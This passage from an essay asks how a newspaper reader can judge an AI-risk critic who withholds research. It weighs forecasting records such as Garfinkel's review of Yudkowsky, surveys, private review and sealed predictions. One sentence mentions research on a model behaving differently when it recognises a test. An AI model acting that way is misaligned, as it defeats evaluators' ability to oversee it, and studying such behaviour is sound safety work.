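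No published data seem to show which of these effects is largest. In the 2023 survey, most groups of invited researchers answered at similar rates, which is some reassurance that the answers represent the people invited, but we can't learn anything from this about people who were never invited. To measure the effect of restraint, somebody would have to follow the same researchers for several years, record who stopped publishing, and ask them why, because some would have stopped for reasons unrelated to their fears, such as retiring or joining a company that forbids publication.

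Many worried researchers clearly still publish. The full title of AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey describes researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", and in the 2023 survey more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey results are a decent guide to what publishing researchers believe, but a poor basis for saying that only a certain percentage of *experts* are worried if some experts are missing from the sample because worry kept them from publishing.

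### Forecasting records

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson can get, because people don't need to understand how a prediction was made to see whether it came true. This holds even if the forecaster has published no research.

The best-known attempt to apply this test to an AI critic is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, from 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had begun to say that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel took the danger seriously, but he argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

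Two of his examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of destroying the world to arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that improved itself without needing much computing power. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content, and Garfinkel thought the events of the following decade fit Hanson's view better.

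Garfinkel called the examples on this list "cherry-picked", admitted that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, and put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel included the prediction anyway because, like Yudkowsky's later views on AI, it showed unusual confidence that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

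Yudkowsky's defenders can also dispute who won the debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that the Go program AlphaGo Zero supported his side. It had a fairly simple design and learned without human games, but after three days of playing against itself it could beat the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, as he expected, though in some of the world's most expensive data centres and not in a basement. A fair assessment of his record would also have to include that he was worried about controlling advanced AI long before most of the field's leading researchers took the problem seriously.

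Garfinkel's article is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, especially in his dates. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since someone can be right that something will happen but wrong about when. His most important prediction, that AI will cause human extinction, also can't be confirmed in time to be useful, because nobody would survive to confirm it.

Organised panels avoid the cherry-picking because everyone answers the same questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting other events. The institute asked when an AI model would, by METR's measure, succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median answer was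 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

It also asked how long these tasks would be by the end of 2026. The best model at the time was at an hour and a half, and the three groups gave medians of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours. This answer will be available years earlier, but it won't do much to separate people who understand AI from people who don't. That would take a question on which the two disagree, and all three groups gave nearly the same answer to this one.

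Experts also disagree with each other. In a 2025 survey by the same institute, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. Counting their papers wouldn't have shown which group to believe. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, the first group will have earned some credit for their forecasts that they couldn't have earned by publishing papers.

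Even careful panels can produce figures that are easy to misread. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's panel of experts, the institute had to reword one result. It had presented 23% as the probability that experts gave to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to what had happened when the time came. Someone could do well on that question by knowing how her colleagues think, even if she knew little about AI.

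The main drawback of forecasting for Ruth is that it takes years. She could start today by writing down what she expects models to do by next June, but the reader has to judge her article this week.

### Papers a critic has no reason to withhold

Published safety work is the closest substitute for the papers Ruth won't write. She might report that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and include enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. Such a paper would show that she can work with real models, and referees would have checked it.

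A missing record of safety research is informative again, because fear of AI gives a critic little reason to withhold such results. Suppose 60% of competent critics and 5% of incompetent ones have published safety research. A critic who has published none then has about a 30% chance of being competent (0.40 ÷ 1.35). That is nearly as damaging as a missing capability record was when nobody was withholding results.

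But applying this test to everyone would be unfair. Some safety results also help people build better models, as the disputes over RLHF and interpretability show, so a cautious researcher may hold those back too. Other results require access that companies can refuse. A critic might also be an economist or a computer-security specialist, whose best work appears in journals that AI researchers don't read. Petersen and colleagues recognised this problem in their climate study, where an accomplished meteorologist could have scored zero.

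Safety researchers also have financial interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A researcher whose grants depend on AI being dangerous has a reason to think it is, just as an engineer with shares in an AI company has an obvious reason to think it is safe, though the researcher usually has much less money at stake.

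### Showing the work in private

If Ruth had two referees check her saving in private, their verdict would give the newspaper reader the same kind of evidence about her that peer review does. Companies already do something similar when they hire researchers based on work that outsiders will never see, and Goldman counts work experience as an appraisal by other experts.

The second opinion adds more if it is independent. Suppose the reader thinks Ruth's method has a 50% chance of working, and a careful referee approves 90% of methods that work and 20% of methods that don't. One approval raises the chance to 82%. A second raises it to 95% if the second referee ran the code himself, but leaves it at 82% if he simply trusted the first. Goldman makes this point about a guru's devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing to what the guru has already said.

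Ruth would therefore do better to choose a referee who thinks her fears are exaggerated. But such a person may see no harm in using the method, and she can't make him forget it. A referee who shares her fears would be more likely to keep the secret, but his word would convince fewer people.

Private review can show that Ruth is good at training models, but not that she is right about where they will lead. The public would also have to trust the referees' judgment.

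### Sealed predictions

Ruth could use a cryptographic hash to prove the date of a prediction, just as she could for an unpublished paper. She could write down how her method works and how soon she expects a rival to find it, then publish a hash of the text. If a company announced the same method eighteen months later, she could release the text and get the credit she gave up by keeping quiet. By then, releasing it would do no further harm.

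Most predictions don't need to be secret, and public ones are easier to trust. A dishonest critic could seal one prediction that a model will pass some test by June and another that it won't, then open only the right one. To prevent this, somebody would have to keep a register of how many predictions each person has sealed, and count any that are never opened as failures.

A few successes could still be luck. Someone who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, so if twenty critics only guessed, one of them would probably look impressive. Luck is easier to rule out with more questions, or with questions that have many possible answers. Goldman notes that engineers who land a spacecraft on the moon have chosen the right series of steps from an endless number of wrong ones, so nobody thinks they guessed. A detailed description of a training method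 that later turns out to work is also unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Ruth's envelope would prove that she had contributory expertise on the day she sealed it, but only once she opens it. If no one else ever finds her method, she may never be able to open it.

### Judging the argument

The newspaper reader could also ignore both careers and judge what Ruth and the engineer say, which is the only test an unknown person can pass immediately.

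Goldman cautioned that much of an expert's argument rests on claims that only other experts can check, and that laypeople usually can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Some philosophers have since argued that laypeople lack the expertise to use any of his five kinds of evidence well.

A layperson can still follow the course of the argument. Goldman thinks that if Ruth answers each of the engineer's points and he answers none of hers, the reader has some reason to believe she knows more, even if the reader can't assess the answers. Goldman warns that skilled debaters can give the same impression with quick, polished replies. A written exchange reduces this advantage, because the slower person has time to look things up and the reader can check whether an answer addresses the question.

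Anyone can also assess parts of Ruth's case. The reader doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask whether a company would delay a profitable product or has kept its earlier promises. On the technical parts, he can ask whether she describes the engineer's position in terms the engineer would accept. She would find that hard to do without some of the interactional expertise that Collins acquired among physicists.

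He can also notice when someone doesn't answer an argument. If Ruth explains why today's tests can't show that a much more capable model would be safe, and the engineer replies only that she has no papers, the engineer hasn't rebutted her. The engineer may still be right, because there may be a good rebuttal that he didn't give.
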